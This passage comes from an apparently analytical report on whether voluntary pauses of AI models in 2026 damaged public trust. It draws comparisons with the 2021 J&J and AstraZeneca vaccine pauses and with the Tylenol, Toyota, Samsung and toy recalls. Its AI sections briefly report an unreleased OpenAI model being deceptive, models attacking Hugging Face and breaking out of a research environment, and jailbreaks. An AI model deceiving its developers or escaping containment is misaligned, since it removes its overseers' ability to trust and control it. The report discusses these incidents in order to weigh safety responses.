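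President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. He had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, and a later White House accord recommended that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. His party won a majority in November, so when Amodei's essay appeared, Washington was about to become more receptive to it.

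Customers had little to react to. Earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but that was because it was short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) covered this together with Altman's talk of a safety pause, so a hasty reader might have thought both were about safety.

None of these reactions measures how much the general public trusted either company. A before-and-after poll could not easily isolate the effect of the pauses, because OpenAI disclosed the government incidents, stopped training and held back a model all between 25 and 28 September.

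### Care, danger or lobbying

A voluntary pause can look like evidence that a company is careful. The best support for that reading is how much the companies gave up, since they could have sought good publicity while giving up less. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used.

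But outsiders cannot verify most of this. After the August pause, some sceptics pointed out that only OpenAI judged whether its safeguards had passed, and others suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient excuse for training that had gone badly. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Neither commenter offered evidence, but Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to find some, since they can see far more of the company's work than the public can.

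People can also take a pause as an admission that the technology is dangerous, and the companies largely agree. OpenAI said publicly that its unreleased model was deceptive, which hardly anyone outside the company could have known otherwise. Someone could hold both this reading and the first, thinking better of OpenAI for holding the model back and worse of AI in general because the model was deceptive. If distrust of one AI spreads to others, as it did in the experiment by Manoli and her colleagues, companies that paused nothing would also lose some trust.

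The third reading is that the companies want rules that suit them. Amodei announced the delays in the same essay in which he asked Congress for legislation, including a power to block dangerous models. Large companies with big safety teams would find such rules easier to meet than small rivals would. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage. Another LessWrong commenter found it suspicious that the six weeks would end around when the new Congress took its seats.

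Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this theory well. He wants the states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company looking for easy rules would probably ask for the opposite. The lobbying itself is also weak evidence of bad faith, because a company that was really frightened would lobby too. A company that stops alone loses ground to competitors, and a rule that binds everyone avoids that problem. Altman had the same problem in September, when he told employees he wanted to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs.

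January may provide better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough. An extension while OpenAI and Google kept training would be expensive and hard to explain as lobbying alone. A prompt restart would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the work had succeeded or that the delay had never been a serious constraint.

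### Stopping before release and after it

The order against Fable 5 took away a model that customers were using, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers had to wait for any improvements it would have brought, but people seldom campaign for a product they have never tried, and no equivalent of #keep4o appeared. The pause mostly hurt OpenAI, through lost sales and any ground its competitors gained. A delay in pretraining is even less visible, because the model has no users and may not have a name.

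An early stop, then, damages trust much less than a late one. But holding back a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the break from the research environment in September, because the models involved had not yet been released. So OpenAI stopped training and internal use as well. Anthropic removed internet access, a more targeted step that let its evaluations continue. But tests without internet access may reveal less about how a model will behave once it is connected.

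Stopping early also requires the company to notice the fault in time. OpenAI noticed it in time with GPT-6.1 Astra, but not with the flattering version of GPT-4o the year before.

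## The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, April 2021

The Johnson & Johnson (J&J) COVID-19 vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly two of every million recipients. This was too rare to notice before release, and the vaccine's main clinical trial had produced a single case. US health authorities halted its use for ten days in April 2021, when about half of American adults had not yet had any COVID-19 vaccine. Several research groups were already surveying thousands of Americans about vaccines every week, so the pause's effect on trust is far better documented than that of any AI pause.

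### Ten days in April

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 27 February. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause because six vaccinated women had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. About 6.8 million Americans had received the vaccine by then, according to Advisory Board's *Is the J&J vaccine 'pause' fueling vaccine hesitancy?* (2021).

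The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases and to warn doctors against treating this disorder with heparin, a common treatment for clots. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agencies had confirmed 15 cases among 7.98 million doses by 21 April. All 15 patients were women, 13 of them under 50, and three had died.

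On 23 April the CDC's outside advisers voted 10–4 to resume use for all adults, and the agencies lifted the pause the same day. The vaccine now carried a warning about clots. The four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. The advisers had these estimates in front of them:

| Option or group | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Hospital admissions prevented | Clotting cases expected |
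|---|---|---|---|
| Resume for all adults, over six months | 586 to 1,435 | 3,926 to 9,395 | 26 |
| Resume only from age 50, over six months | 54 to 257 | 1,361 to 3,532 | 2 |
| Per million doses, women aged 18 to 49 | 6 | 297 | 7 |
| Per million doses, women aged 50 and over | 394 | 2,454 | 1 |

In the model, an age limit would have prevented 24 of the 26 expected clotting cases but led to about 530 to 1,180 more deaths, depending on how fast the virus was spreading. This was partly because vaccinated people protect others. The advisers also worried that a limit would hurt people who had trouble getting to a second appointment, since the J&J vaccine needed only one dose.

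The last two rows compare the J&J vaccine with no vaccine. But the dissenters had a point, because a 35-year-old woman who could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead had little reason to take J&J's. No cases of this brain clotting had been reported after either of those vaccines.

The J&J vaccine never recovered. In May 2022 the FDA restricted it to adults who could not get, or would not accept, a different one. A year later, according to FDA's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine*, the manufacturer asked the agency to withdraw the authorisation because the government's last lots had expired and there was no US demand for more. The FDA revoked it on 1 June 2023. The pause does not explain all of this. The vaccine also had early manufacturing problems, which Bloomberg's *FDA Revokes Authorization of J&J’s Covid Vaccine as Demand Wanes* mentions, and the clots would have put people off however the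 authorities had handled them.

### Confidence in one vaccine collapses

The pollster YouGov was already running a survey when the pause was announced, and it questioned 1,083 people before the news and another 407 afterwards. *Public confidence in Johnson & Johnson vaccine plummets after FDA pause* (Hogberg, 2021) reports that 52% of the first group considered the J&J vaccine safe, compared with 37% of the second. The share who considered it unsafe was 26% in the first group and 39% in the second. The second group's margin of error was about five points, but the drop is too large to be chance, and little else can have changed within a few days.

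Willingness to take the vaccine fell even more. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* drew on more than 40,000 responses a week. Among unvaccinated adults who wanted a vaccine, the share who would accept J&J's fell from 47% on 12 April to 19% a week into the pause. Nearly all the known patients were women under 50, yet the drop was about as large among men and older people. Demand for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines stayed level or rose slightly.

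People may have reacted so strongly because they overestimated the danger. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the CDC's web page about the pause to two groups of unvaccinated adults between 19 and 23 April. The first group was 271 people with neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and the second was 286 people selected regardless of their views. The page mentioned "a small number of reports" of the clots. The pause was based on six reports, but 69% of the first group and 47% of the second guessed that there were 100 or more. Many also guessed that at least ten people had died.

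Most participants found the page clear and easy to read, so its failure on this point seems to have gone unnoticed. People who understood it better were less likely to refuse vaccination, though they may have understood it better because they already had a positive view of vaccines. The participants came from a paid survey website and do not represent Americans in general. Even so, the CDC could easily have printed the number.

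### Willingness to be vaccinated holds

The drop in confidence hardly affected people's willingness to get any COVID-19 vaccine at all. The COVID States Project, run by researchers at four American universities, surveyed more than 18,750 people between 1 and 26 April. About three-quarters had heard of the pause. People in the two categories most enthusiastic about vaccination made up 70% of the sample before the pause, 69% during it and 70% afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021).

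Different people answered in each period, so differences between the groups could have hidden a change in attitudes. The COVID States Project therefore resurveyed, on 17 to 19 April, 1,143 unvaccinated people who had answered before the pause. Their attitudes were mostly stable and moved slightly in favour of vaccination. The project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* attributes the shift largely to people who had been hesitant in early April and were vaccinated by late April. Actual vaccination is better evidence than a stated intention, but the follow-up came within a week of the announcement, too soon to detect a slow loss of confidence.

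Carnegie Mellon University ran an even larger survey, of almost 40,000 Facebook users a day, which could detect smaller changes. Reinhart (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension*, analysed about 1.5 million responses. The share of people who had received a vaccine or would accept one had been rising steadily. It fell by about one percentage point for a few days when news of the pause broke, then returned to its earlier level. Reinhart published this on the day the pause ended, so he couldn't tell whether the rise would resume.

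Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, applied an interrupted time series analysis to the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, which ran every two weeks from 6 January to 26 April. They found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy among American adults, but people who were already hesitant became significantly more worried about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness. The data end 13 days after the announcement, so they cover only about one survey round after it. One round can reveal a sudden jump but provides little evidence about a new trend.

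*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) is the study with the longest follow-up. It combined two online surveys of people who had landed on dead web addresses, one from 30 March to 1 May and the other from 30 April to 13 May. Among the 56,193 unvaccinated respondents, the share who would delay or refuse vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising. If the pause had frightened many people, the rise should have sped up.

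The slowdown during the pause could be chance. The levelling off afterwards is less certain than it looks, because all the data after 1 May came from the second survey, whose respondents differed from those of the first in race and region. Only 5% to 7% of those who saw either survey took part.

None of these American studies separates the effect of the pause from the effect of the clots, because everybody heard about both together. But if the two together barely changed general willingness to be vaccinated, the pause probably did not reduce it much. A large reduction from the pause would mean that news of the clots alone would have made people more willing, which is hard to believe.

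### How both results can be true

The polls that showed a collapse and the surveys that showed stability asked about different things. Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, collected polls of both kinds. Some of his figures are in this table with those from the other surveys:

| Question | Before the pause | After the announcement | Source |
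|---|---|---|---|
| **About J&J's vaccine** | | | |
| Consider it safe | 52% | 37% | Hogberg |
| Would take it (unvaccinated people who want a vaccine) | 47% | 19% | SurveyMonkey |
| Would choose it first | 29% | 17% | Jacobson |
| **About COVID-19 vaccines in general** | | | |
| In the two most enthusiastic categories | 70% | 69%, then 70% | Northwestern University |
| Would refuse or are unsure | 40% | 32% by early May | Jacobson |

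Someone who distrusted only the J&J brand and chose Pfizer's vaccine instead would lower the figures in the first half of the table and leave those in the second half unchanged. If the same person had distrusted the whole category, they would have given up on COVID-19 vaccines altogether. Most Americans had an easy alternative, since J&J's vaccine made up only about 4% of the doses given, according to KFF Health News' *How the J&J pause affects the total vaccination effort*.

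Some people did come to distrust the whole category. In the second survey by Salmon and colleagues, unvaccinated people read a short description of the pause, and 43% then said it made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. Their trust in the CDC made a great difference:

| Effect of the information about the pause | Trust the CDC | Do not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Less willing to take Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine | 22% | 64% |
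| More willing to take one of them | 44% | 13% |
| More trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust in that system | 13% | 52% |

Most people who trusted the CDC saw the pause as a sign that the safety system was working, while many who did not trust it felt that the pause confirmed their suspicions. After reading about the pause, 34% of respondents trusted the safety system more and 40% reported no effect, leaving about a quarter who trusted it less. In another poll in Jacobson's collection, 88% of people who knew about the pause thought it was a responsible decision.

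The 43% is probably too high. People asked whether news changed their minds tend to overstate the change, especially if they already disliked vaccines. Mishra and Dexter used a counterfactual question, which they consider less prone to this error, and about three-quarters of their participants reported no change in their intention to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. A third of the people in the second survey by Salmon and his colleagues also first learned of the pause from the questionnaire.

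A smaller survey, *COVID-19 vaccination preferences during a pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine administration* (2023), offers some evidence that doubts extended to other vaccines. Of the unvaccinated people who had heard of the clots, 61% wanted no vaccine at all, compared with 41% of those who had not. The news may have put them off, but people who distrust vaccines may also pay more attention to bad news about them. The survey included only about 340 unvaccinated people and questioned them once, so its results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

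### Why vaccination slowed

American vaccination rates began to fall at about the time of the pause. Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford honours thesis, makes the strongest case that the pause was responsible. The thesis treats vaccination like the spread of a new technology to estimate how many people would have had a first dose without the pause. Actual first doses fell short of this estimate by 1.2 million a week, or 11 million people by mid-June. The shortfall affected all manufacturers, which would mean that distrust had spread to COVID-19 vaccines in general. Kohler estimates that it may have led to as many as 500 additional deaths from COVID-19, far more than the pause could have prevented by avoiding clots.

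The rival explanation is that the people most willing to be vaccinated had already had their injections. Suppose that 60 of 100 adults want a vaccine and 40 do not. Once 45 of the willing have had theirs, 40 of the 55 unvaccinated adults are unwilling. Without anyone changing their mind, hesitancy among the unvaccinated has risen from 40% to 73% and clinics have become less busy.

The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* concludes that rapid vaccination had largely used up the supply of enthusiastic people. Hesitancy among the unvaccinated was already rising in the two weeks before the pause. Jacobson calls a Kaiser Family Foundation finding the strongest evidence of harm. Among people not yet convinced that they should get a vaccine right away, the share worried about serious side effects rose from 70% in March to 81% in late April. The departure of more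 willing people may explain part of this rise, because the group no longer contained quite the same people. Among women in the group, though, the share rose from 77% to 92%, and since nearly all the known patients were women, some of that increase was probably a real reaction to the news.

Kohler's estimate depends on how well the model predicts when the supply of people willing to be vaccinated would run out. If the predicted date is too late, the estimate includes an ordinary slowdown that the pause didn't cause. If eleven million people, about 4% of American adults, had turned against vaccination in April, surveys that could detect a change of one percentage point should have shown it.

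The surveys might have missed people who only put off vaccination. Someone who had planned to get a vaccine in May but waited until July would count as missing in mid-June, even though he would have told pollsters he was willing. The surveys also reached few of the people for whom J&J's vaccine mattered most. Before the pause, 68% of the local vaccination programmes that the CDC questioned were directing it to homeless people and 64% to people who could not leave home, according to MacNeil and colleagues. Needing only one dose was a great advantage for these groups. Some of them probably went without a vaccine because of the pause, whatever they thought of its safety, and an online questionnaire was unlikely to reach them. The pause may therefore have slowed vaccination a little, but an effect of 11 million people is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

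### The AstraZeneca suspensions in Europe

European governments had faced a similar decision a month earlier. By 10 March 2021, doctors had reported 30 cases of clots among about 5 million Europeans who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using it on 11 March, and by 16 March 17 EU countries had suspended it. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries resumed within days. News of the clots also reached people in the countries that never suspended the vaccine, so those countries provide the comparison group that the American studies lack.

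Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, made the best use of this. They analysed answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries, collected between 12 February and 28 March, and counted people as hesitant if they thought they were unlikely to take a vaccine. Before 16 March, hesitancy followed similar trends in the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine and those that didn't. Afterwards it rose by 5 to 7.5 percentage points more in the countries that had suspended it, depending on the adjustments. The higher estimates could be nearer the truth, because the lower ones adjust for trust in institutions, which the suspensions may have reduced.

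A simple before-and-after comparison of the same survey gives a larger figure. Bloomberg's *Vaccine Hesitancy Rose in EU After Pause in AstraZeneca Shots* reported hesitancy of 25% before the suspensions and 34% after. Part of that nine-point rise would have happened anyway, because hesitancy was already growing.

Comparisons between countries are also imperfect, because people follow the news from abroad. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, used daily data from eight Western countries and found that acceptance fell in several of them, partly in response to suspensions elsewhere. If hesitancy also rose in countries that kept using the vaccine, the difference between them and the countries that suspended it understates the total effect of the suspensions.

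To avoid this problem, *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) compared the same survey's results week by week across the EU. Hesitancy was about 4 points higher in the week after most of the suspensions, but the effect soon faded. It was concentrated among people with little trust in science, while those with high trust hardly reacted. Americans' reactions to the CDC's vaccine pause had differed in a similar way.

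It is less clear whether Europeans acted on their doubts. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared actual vaccinations in 19 countries that paused and 9 that did not. First doses were half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be chance. But the study's P value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the result can't rule out a moderate fall and doesn't contradict the surveys. Vaccination also depends on supply. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for deliveries, but where doses are scarce, somebody else will usually take an appointment that a frightened person gives up.

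National results varied:

- In the Netherlands, de Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions*, found no significant change in general intentions. Trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale.
- In France, willingness went from 50% before the suspension to 49% during it and 54% a few days after it ended, according to YouGov figures in New Statesman (2021).
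- In Italy, the suspension led people to exaggerate the risk and increased hesitancy, according to VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy*.
- The United Kingdom kept using the vaccine, and University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* reports no effect there.

The evidence on trust in institutions is weaker than the evidence on hesitancy. In the survey that Agosti and colleagues used, trust in governments, the EU, drug companies and health services reached its lowest point a few days before most of the suspensions, then levelled off or rose slightly. This would suggest that the clots reduced trust and the suspensions stopped the decline. Later in the paper, however, the researchers write that trust in governments and drug companies declined more strongly after the suspension, and they do not resolve the contradiction.

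The European suspensions seem to have caused some collateral distrust, at least for a week or two, while the American pause seems to have caused little that was measurable. One possible reason is that Europeans heard conflicting advice. The World Health Organization recommended continuing to use the AstraZeneca vaccine while one government after another suspended it. In the US, the two responsible agencies acted together. Another possible reason is that Americans could easily get a different vaccine. No study has tested either explanation.

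### What carries over to AI

Prior trust in the authority probably matters in AI incidents too. Someone who already suspected the US government of punishing Anthropic was unlikely to find the order against Claude Fable 5 reassuring, just as many people who distrusted the CDC took its vaccine pause as bad news. Opposite reactions from people who trust the authority and people who don't can cancel out in a public average, so a company or regulator that looks only at the average may conclude that the response had no effect.

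The finding that distrust mostly stayed with one brand is harder to apply to AI. Americans had a good reason to treat Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines differently, because those used another technology and had no reported cases of the brain clots. AI companies can seldom offer such a reason. Their models work in much the same way, and distrust of one AI spreads easily to others, so pausing one model might affect its rivals more than the J&J pause affected Pfizer.

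The J&J vaccine also had better substitutes than GPT-4o did. Anyone who had already had the J&J injection lost nothing when the pause began, and most others could get another COVID-19 vaccine. Many #keep4o protesters did not accept GPT-5 as a substitute for GPT-4o, so their position was closer to that of the homeless and housebound people who needed a single-dose vaccine.

The openness of the American decision would be easy to copy. The agencies gave their reason on the first day, and their advisers reviewed the evidence and voted within ten days. Salmon and colleagues suggest that this kind of transparency helped protect confidence. They may well be right, but they had no secretive pause to compare it with.

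The biggest difference from AI incidents is that health authorities could measure how rare the harm was. They knew how many doses people had received and how many cases doctors had confirmed, so they could estimate seven clotting cases per million doses in younger women. AI companies can count requests, but much of the harm happens where they can't see it. An attacker who finds a jailbreak will also reuse and share it, so a low rate one week doesn't guarantee a low rate the next. Without reliable counts, a company that pauses a model cannot tell people how rare the harm is. People will have to guess, and those who read the CDC's web page guessed far too high.

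## What product recalls did to trust and sales

In the autumn of 1982, somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's painkiller, and the company withdrew 31 million bottles. A year later the brand had regained most of its market share, and the case became the textbook example of a fast, drastic response that restored trust.

Sales figures after a recall can reveal a loss of trust that people wouldn't mention to a pollster. But sales also fall when a product isn't in the shops, which makes the figures for all three recalls below harder to interpret. The market shares are for painkillers in the US, cars in the US and smartphones worldwide.

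| | Tylenol, 1982 | Toyota, 2009–10 | Samsung Galaxy Note 7, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Capsules that a stranger had poisoned | Accelerator pedals that could stick or catch on a floor mat | Batteries that could catch fire |
| Scale | 31 million bottles | Nearly 4 million vehicles in the first recall, 7.1 million in all recalls of 2010 | About 2.5 million phones |
| Cost | $50 million after tax | More than $1 billion (estimate) | $5 billion, later up to $17 billion in lost revenue (estimates) |
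| Share before | 35% | 17% in 2009 | 23.3% a year earlier |
| Share at its lowest | 7% | Just above 14% in January 2010 | 18.5% at the end of 2016 |
| Share later | Nearly 29% after a year | 15.2% for the whole of 2010 | 26.1% in early 2017 |

### Tylenol and the seal on the bottle

Seven people in the Chicago area died after taking cyanide-laced Tylenol capsules, the first of them on 29 September 1982. Johnson & Johnson first withdrew only the lot that the poisoned capsules came from, according to EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*. It extended the recall to the whole country on 5 October, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022).

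Some officials opposed the wider recall for much the same reason that people now oppose drastic responses to AI incidents. According to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), the FDA feared that the recall would add to the panic, and the FBI worried that it would teach terrorists how to cripple a large corporation. James Burke, the company's chairman, went ahead anyway, even though Tylenol had earned 17% of the company's net income the year before, according to Fortune (2024).

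Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 7%, and in a poll most of its users said they would probably never return to the capsules. But the capsules began to reappear after ten weeks, and by October 1983 the brand had recovered more than four-fifths of its old share.

Factors other than the recall could explain much of the brand's recovery. The poisoner came from outside the company, so customers had no reason to think that Johnson & Johnson had been careless or had hidden anything. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company at the time, told Retro Report that "trust was lost in the packaging", which the company could replace. It presented a triple-sealed, tamper-resistant package on 11 November, and buyers could then check the seal to see that nobody had opened the bottle.

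Johnson & Johnson also spent heavily on persuasion. It gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each, which would have cost $200 million if all were redeemed, and its sales staff made a million calls on doctors and pharmacists. The Los Angeles Times article *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* puts the cost of the whole campaign at more than $100 million. The low point of 7% was not due to distrust alone, since shops had no capsules to sell for weeks.

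The recall very probably helped, if only because capsules left on the shelves might have killed people, and a later death would have been hard to forgive. But we can't tell from this case how much of the recovery came from the recall and how much from the seals and coupons.

Investors were much less forgiving than customers, at least at first. Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion, according to *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992). That is about 23 times the cost of the recall, even using the higher estimate of $100 million from The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain*. The other 28 drug companies in the study lost an average of $310 million each, but their shares barely moved after the poisonings and fell around the time the government was drafting new packaging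 rules. Investors in those companies seem to have worried more about the cost of regulation than about frightened customers.

A second poisoning killed a woman in New York in 1986, and the company's shares fell again despite its admired response in 1982. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, compared the later poisonings of various painkillers and found significant stock-market losses only for Tylenol. His explanation is that Tylenol, as the leading brand, had the most to lose.

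Like the Tylenol poisoning, an AI jailbreak involves an outsider making a working product dangerous. But an AI company has no equivalent of a tamper-evident seal to show customers. When Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, customers could notice the improvement only when it refused a harmless request.

### Toyota and the slow recall

On 29 September 2009 Toyota decided to recall nearly 4 million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota*. The newspaper's reporters doubted that mats were the whole explanation. In January 2010 Toyota announced another recall, of 2.3 million vehicles in the United States, because the pedals themselves could stick. On 26 January it stopped selling eight models, and within days drivers in the United States and Japan were complaining about the brakes of the new Prius.

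Toyota's US sales in January 2010 were 16% lower than a year earlier, and its market share fell from 17% to just above 14%, TradeArabia (2010) reported. Toyota could not sell eight of its models for the last six days of that month. Those models had made up 57% of its US sales in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota recall list*. Losing 57% of sales for six of 31 days would reduce the month's sales by about 11%, even if every customer still trusted Toyota. This rough estimate suggests that the halt in sales could account for most of the fall, though car sales aren't spread evenly over a month.

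The annual figure is more useful because Toyota was selling its full range again for most of the year. InvestorPlace's *Can Toyota Move Past Stigma of 2010 Recalls?* puts Toyota's 2010 market share at 15.2%, about a tenth lower than in 2009, and attributes much of the drop to the recalls. Rivals also contributed to the drop. MPR News' *GM Jan. sales rise 14 pct; Toyota sales drop* (2010) reported that Ford and GM offered incentives to Toyota drivers who traded in their cars. GM and Chrysler had also gone through bankruptcy in 2009, which may have made Toyota's share unusually high that year.

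Toyota paid almost $50 million in government fines for starting three of its recalls too slowly, and it later agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle a lawsuit over unintended acceleration. By then it had issued a series of recalls, and each new one gave customers a reason to doubt the explanation for the one before. Cruise had a similar problem in 2023, when officials had to learn from others what its driverless car had done after the first impact in a crash.

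The Toyota and Tylenol recalls differed in much more than speed, although people often compare them to show that speed decides the outcome. Toyota had built the defect into its product, its customers could not see whether a repair had worked, and a car is harder to replace than a bottle of pills. If Toyota had responded faster, it would probably have paid smaller fines, but nobody can say how many more cars it would have sold.

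### Samsung and the replacement that failed

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016 and recalled it within weeks, after batteries had overheated and caught fire. The company gave customers replacement phones and assured them that these were safe (Fortune, 2016). When the replacements also caught fire, Samsung stopped production on 11 October and withdrew the phone permanently.

After the first recall, analysts had expected Samsung to fix the fault and lose about $5 billion in missed sales and recall expenses. After the repair failed and Samsung cancelled the phone, Credit Suisse estimated that the company might otherwise have sold up to 19 million of the phones and earned $17 billion in revenue from them, according to Fortune's report on the fallout (2016). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the revenue figure doesn't subtract the cost of making the phones, but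 the second failure clearly made Samsung's losses much larger.

Samsung's share of the premium phone market fell from 35% in August to 17% in December, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung Smartphone Sales Plummeted Worldwide Due to Galaxy Note 7* (Pressman, 2017). Once again, the product was not on sale, and Apple had just released the iPhone 7. Buyers who wanted a large new phone that Christmas could not have chosen a Note 7, however much they trusted it.

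The damage looks smaller across all of Samsung's phones. According to CDRinfo, Samsung's market share fell from 23.3% in the third quarter of 2015 to 20.0% a year later, and the Galaxy S7 helped keep up sales during the crisis. The Register's *Samsung share plummets* (2016) cites CCS Insight analysts, who blamed the decline on Samsung's withdrawal from cheap phones. The Note 7 made up only 3% of shipments in the third quarter of 2016. By the first quarter of 2017, Samsung had 26.1% of the market, according to Fortune (2017). Some of that rebound was seasonal, since Apple's share usually drops after Christmas, and the figures come from different research firms. Still, customers who had lost faith in the whole brand would not have come back within three months.

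Samsung mistakenly promised safety before it had a repair that worked. An AI company takes the same risk when it brings a model back with a new safeguard. If the safeguard fails, customers have to decide whether to believe the company's second promise after its first was wrong.

### Damage to products that nobody recalled

Samsung's customers seem to have blamed one model. Parents reacted differently in 2007, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of household goods, announced a wave of recalls of toys and other children's products. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, usually from paint, and nearly all came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) examined monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from January 2005 to December 2007.

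After a manufacturer recalled a type of toy, its Christmas sales of that type were about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing also sold about 25% less at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. Manufacturers with recalls lost no extra sales on their other types of toys, and even sold more of them than manufacturers without recalls did. Parents may not have known which company made which toys. Few people realise, for example, that Fisher-Price belongs to Mattel.

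The researchers acknowledge that the 25% estimate is uncertain, because toys go in and out of fashion and it is hard to estimate what a company would have sold in a normal year. They point out that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43% from 2006 to 2007, so a weak economy is unlikely to explain the drop. A Harris Poll of 2,565 adults in October 2007 also fits their account: 33% planned to buy fewer toys because of the recalls, and 45% said they would avoid toys from China. The final version of the study, by Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), counts 212 recalls instead of 276, but it still finds large losses among manufacturers that had no recalls.

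This may not have been collateral distrust. The manufacturers without recalls mostly produced in China too, so parents who avoided their toys were making a reasonable guess about a shared practice. Their toys were less clearly different from the recalled ones than Pfizer's vaccine was from Johnson & Johnson's, which used a different technology.

Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, found a similar pattern in online posts about 48 car models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model led to more complaints about the same brand's other models and about rival brands' cars of the same class. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and a dominant brand harmed a smaller one more than the reverse. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* reports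 that other brands shared in 67% to 74% of the effect of negative chatter, and that a 1% increase in concern about a rival's model cost a model about $3.8 million in sales a month.

Sales in January 2010 only partly fit the idea that Toyota's disgrace hurt other Japanese brands. Honda's sales fell by 5% while GM's rose by 14%, but sales at Nissan, which is also Japanese, rose by 16%. The Mail & Guardian reported that Honda had deliberately not pursued Toyota's customers, which may explain its result better than its nationality does. GM's gains were not obviously deserved, because some of the GM brands that advertised heavily after the recall used the same accelerator pedal as Toyota, according to Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024).

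Shoppers report doing much the same with food. *American shoppers are so rattled by surging FDA recalls* (Sataua, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 67% of American adults said they had avoided a whole category of food after a recall, up from 60% the year before, and 59% said they had thrown away food even though the recall did not cover their region. GS1 US, the organisation behind the barcode, commissioned the survey and has an interest in the finding because it is promoting a new barcode that would let shoppers check whether their package is affected. People may also exaggerate how cautious they are. But the toy study found losses of this kind in sales data, which makes the survey easier to believe.

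### Why investors and customers disagree about early recalls

A company that finds a fault can recall the product before anyone is hurt, or wait until injuries or a regulator force it to. The research on which is better seems contradictory.

Much of the research on product recalls consists of event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected given how the rest of the market moved. The best-known early study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), found that shareholders lost far more than the recall cost, by one calculation twelve times as much. Its data included 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981, and competitors' shareholders also lost money. Later researchers mostly agree that recalls depress share prices, though Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) found no significant effect.

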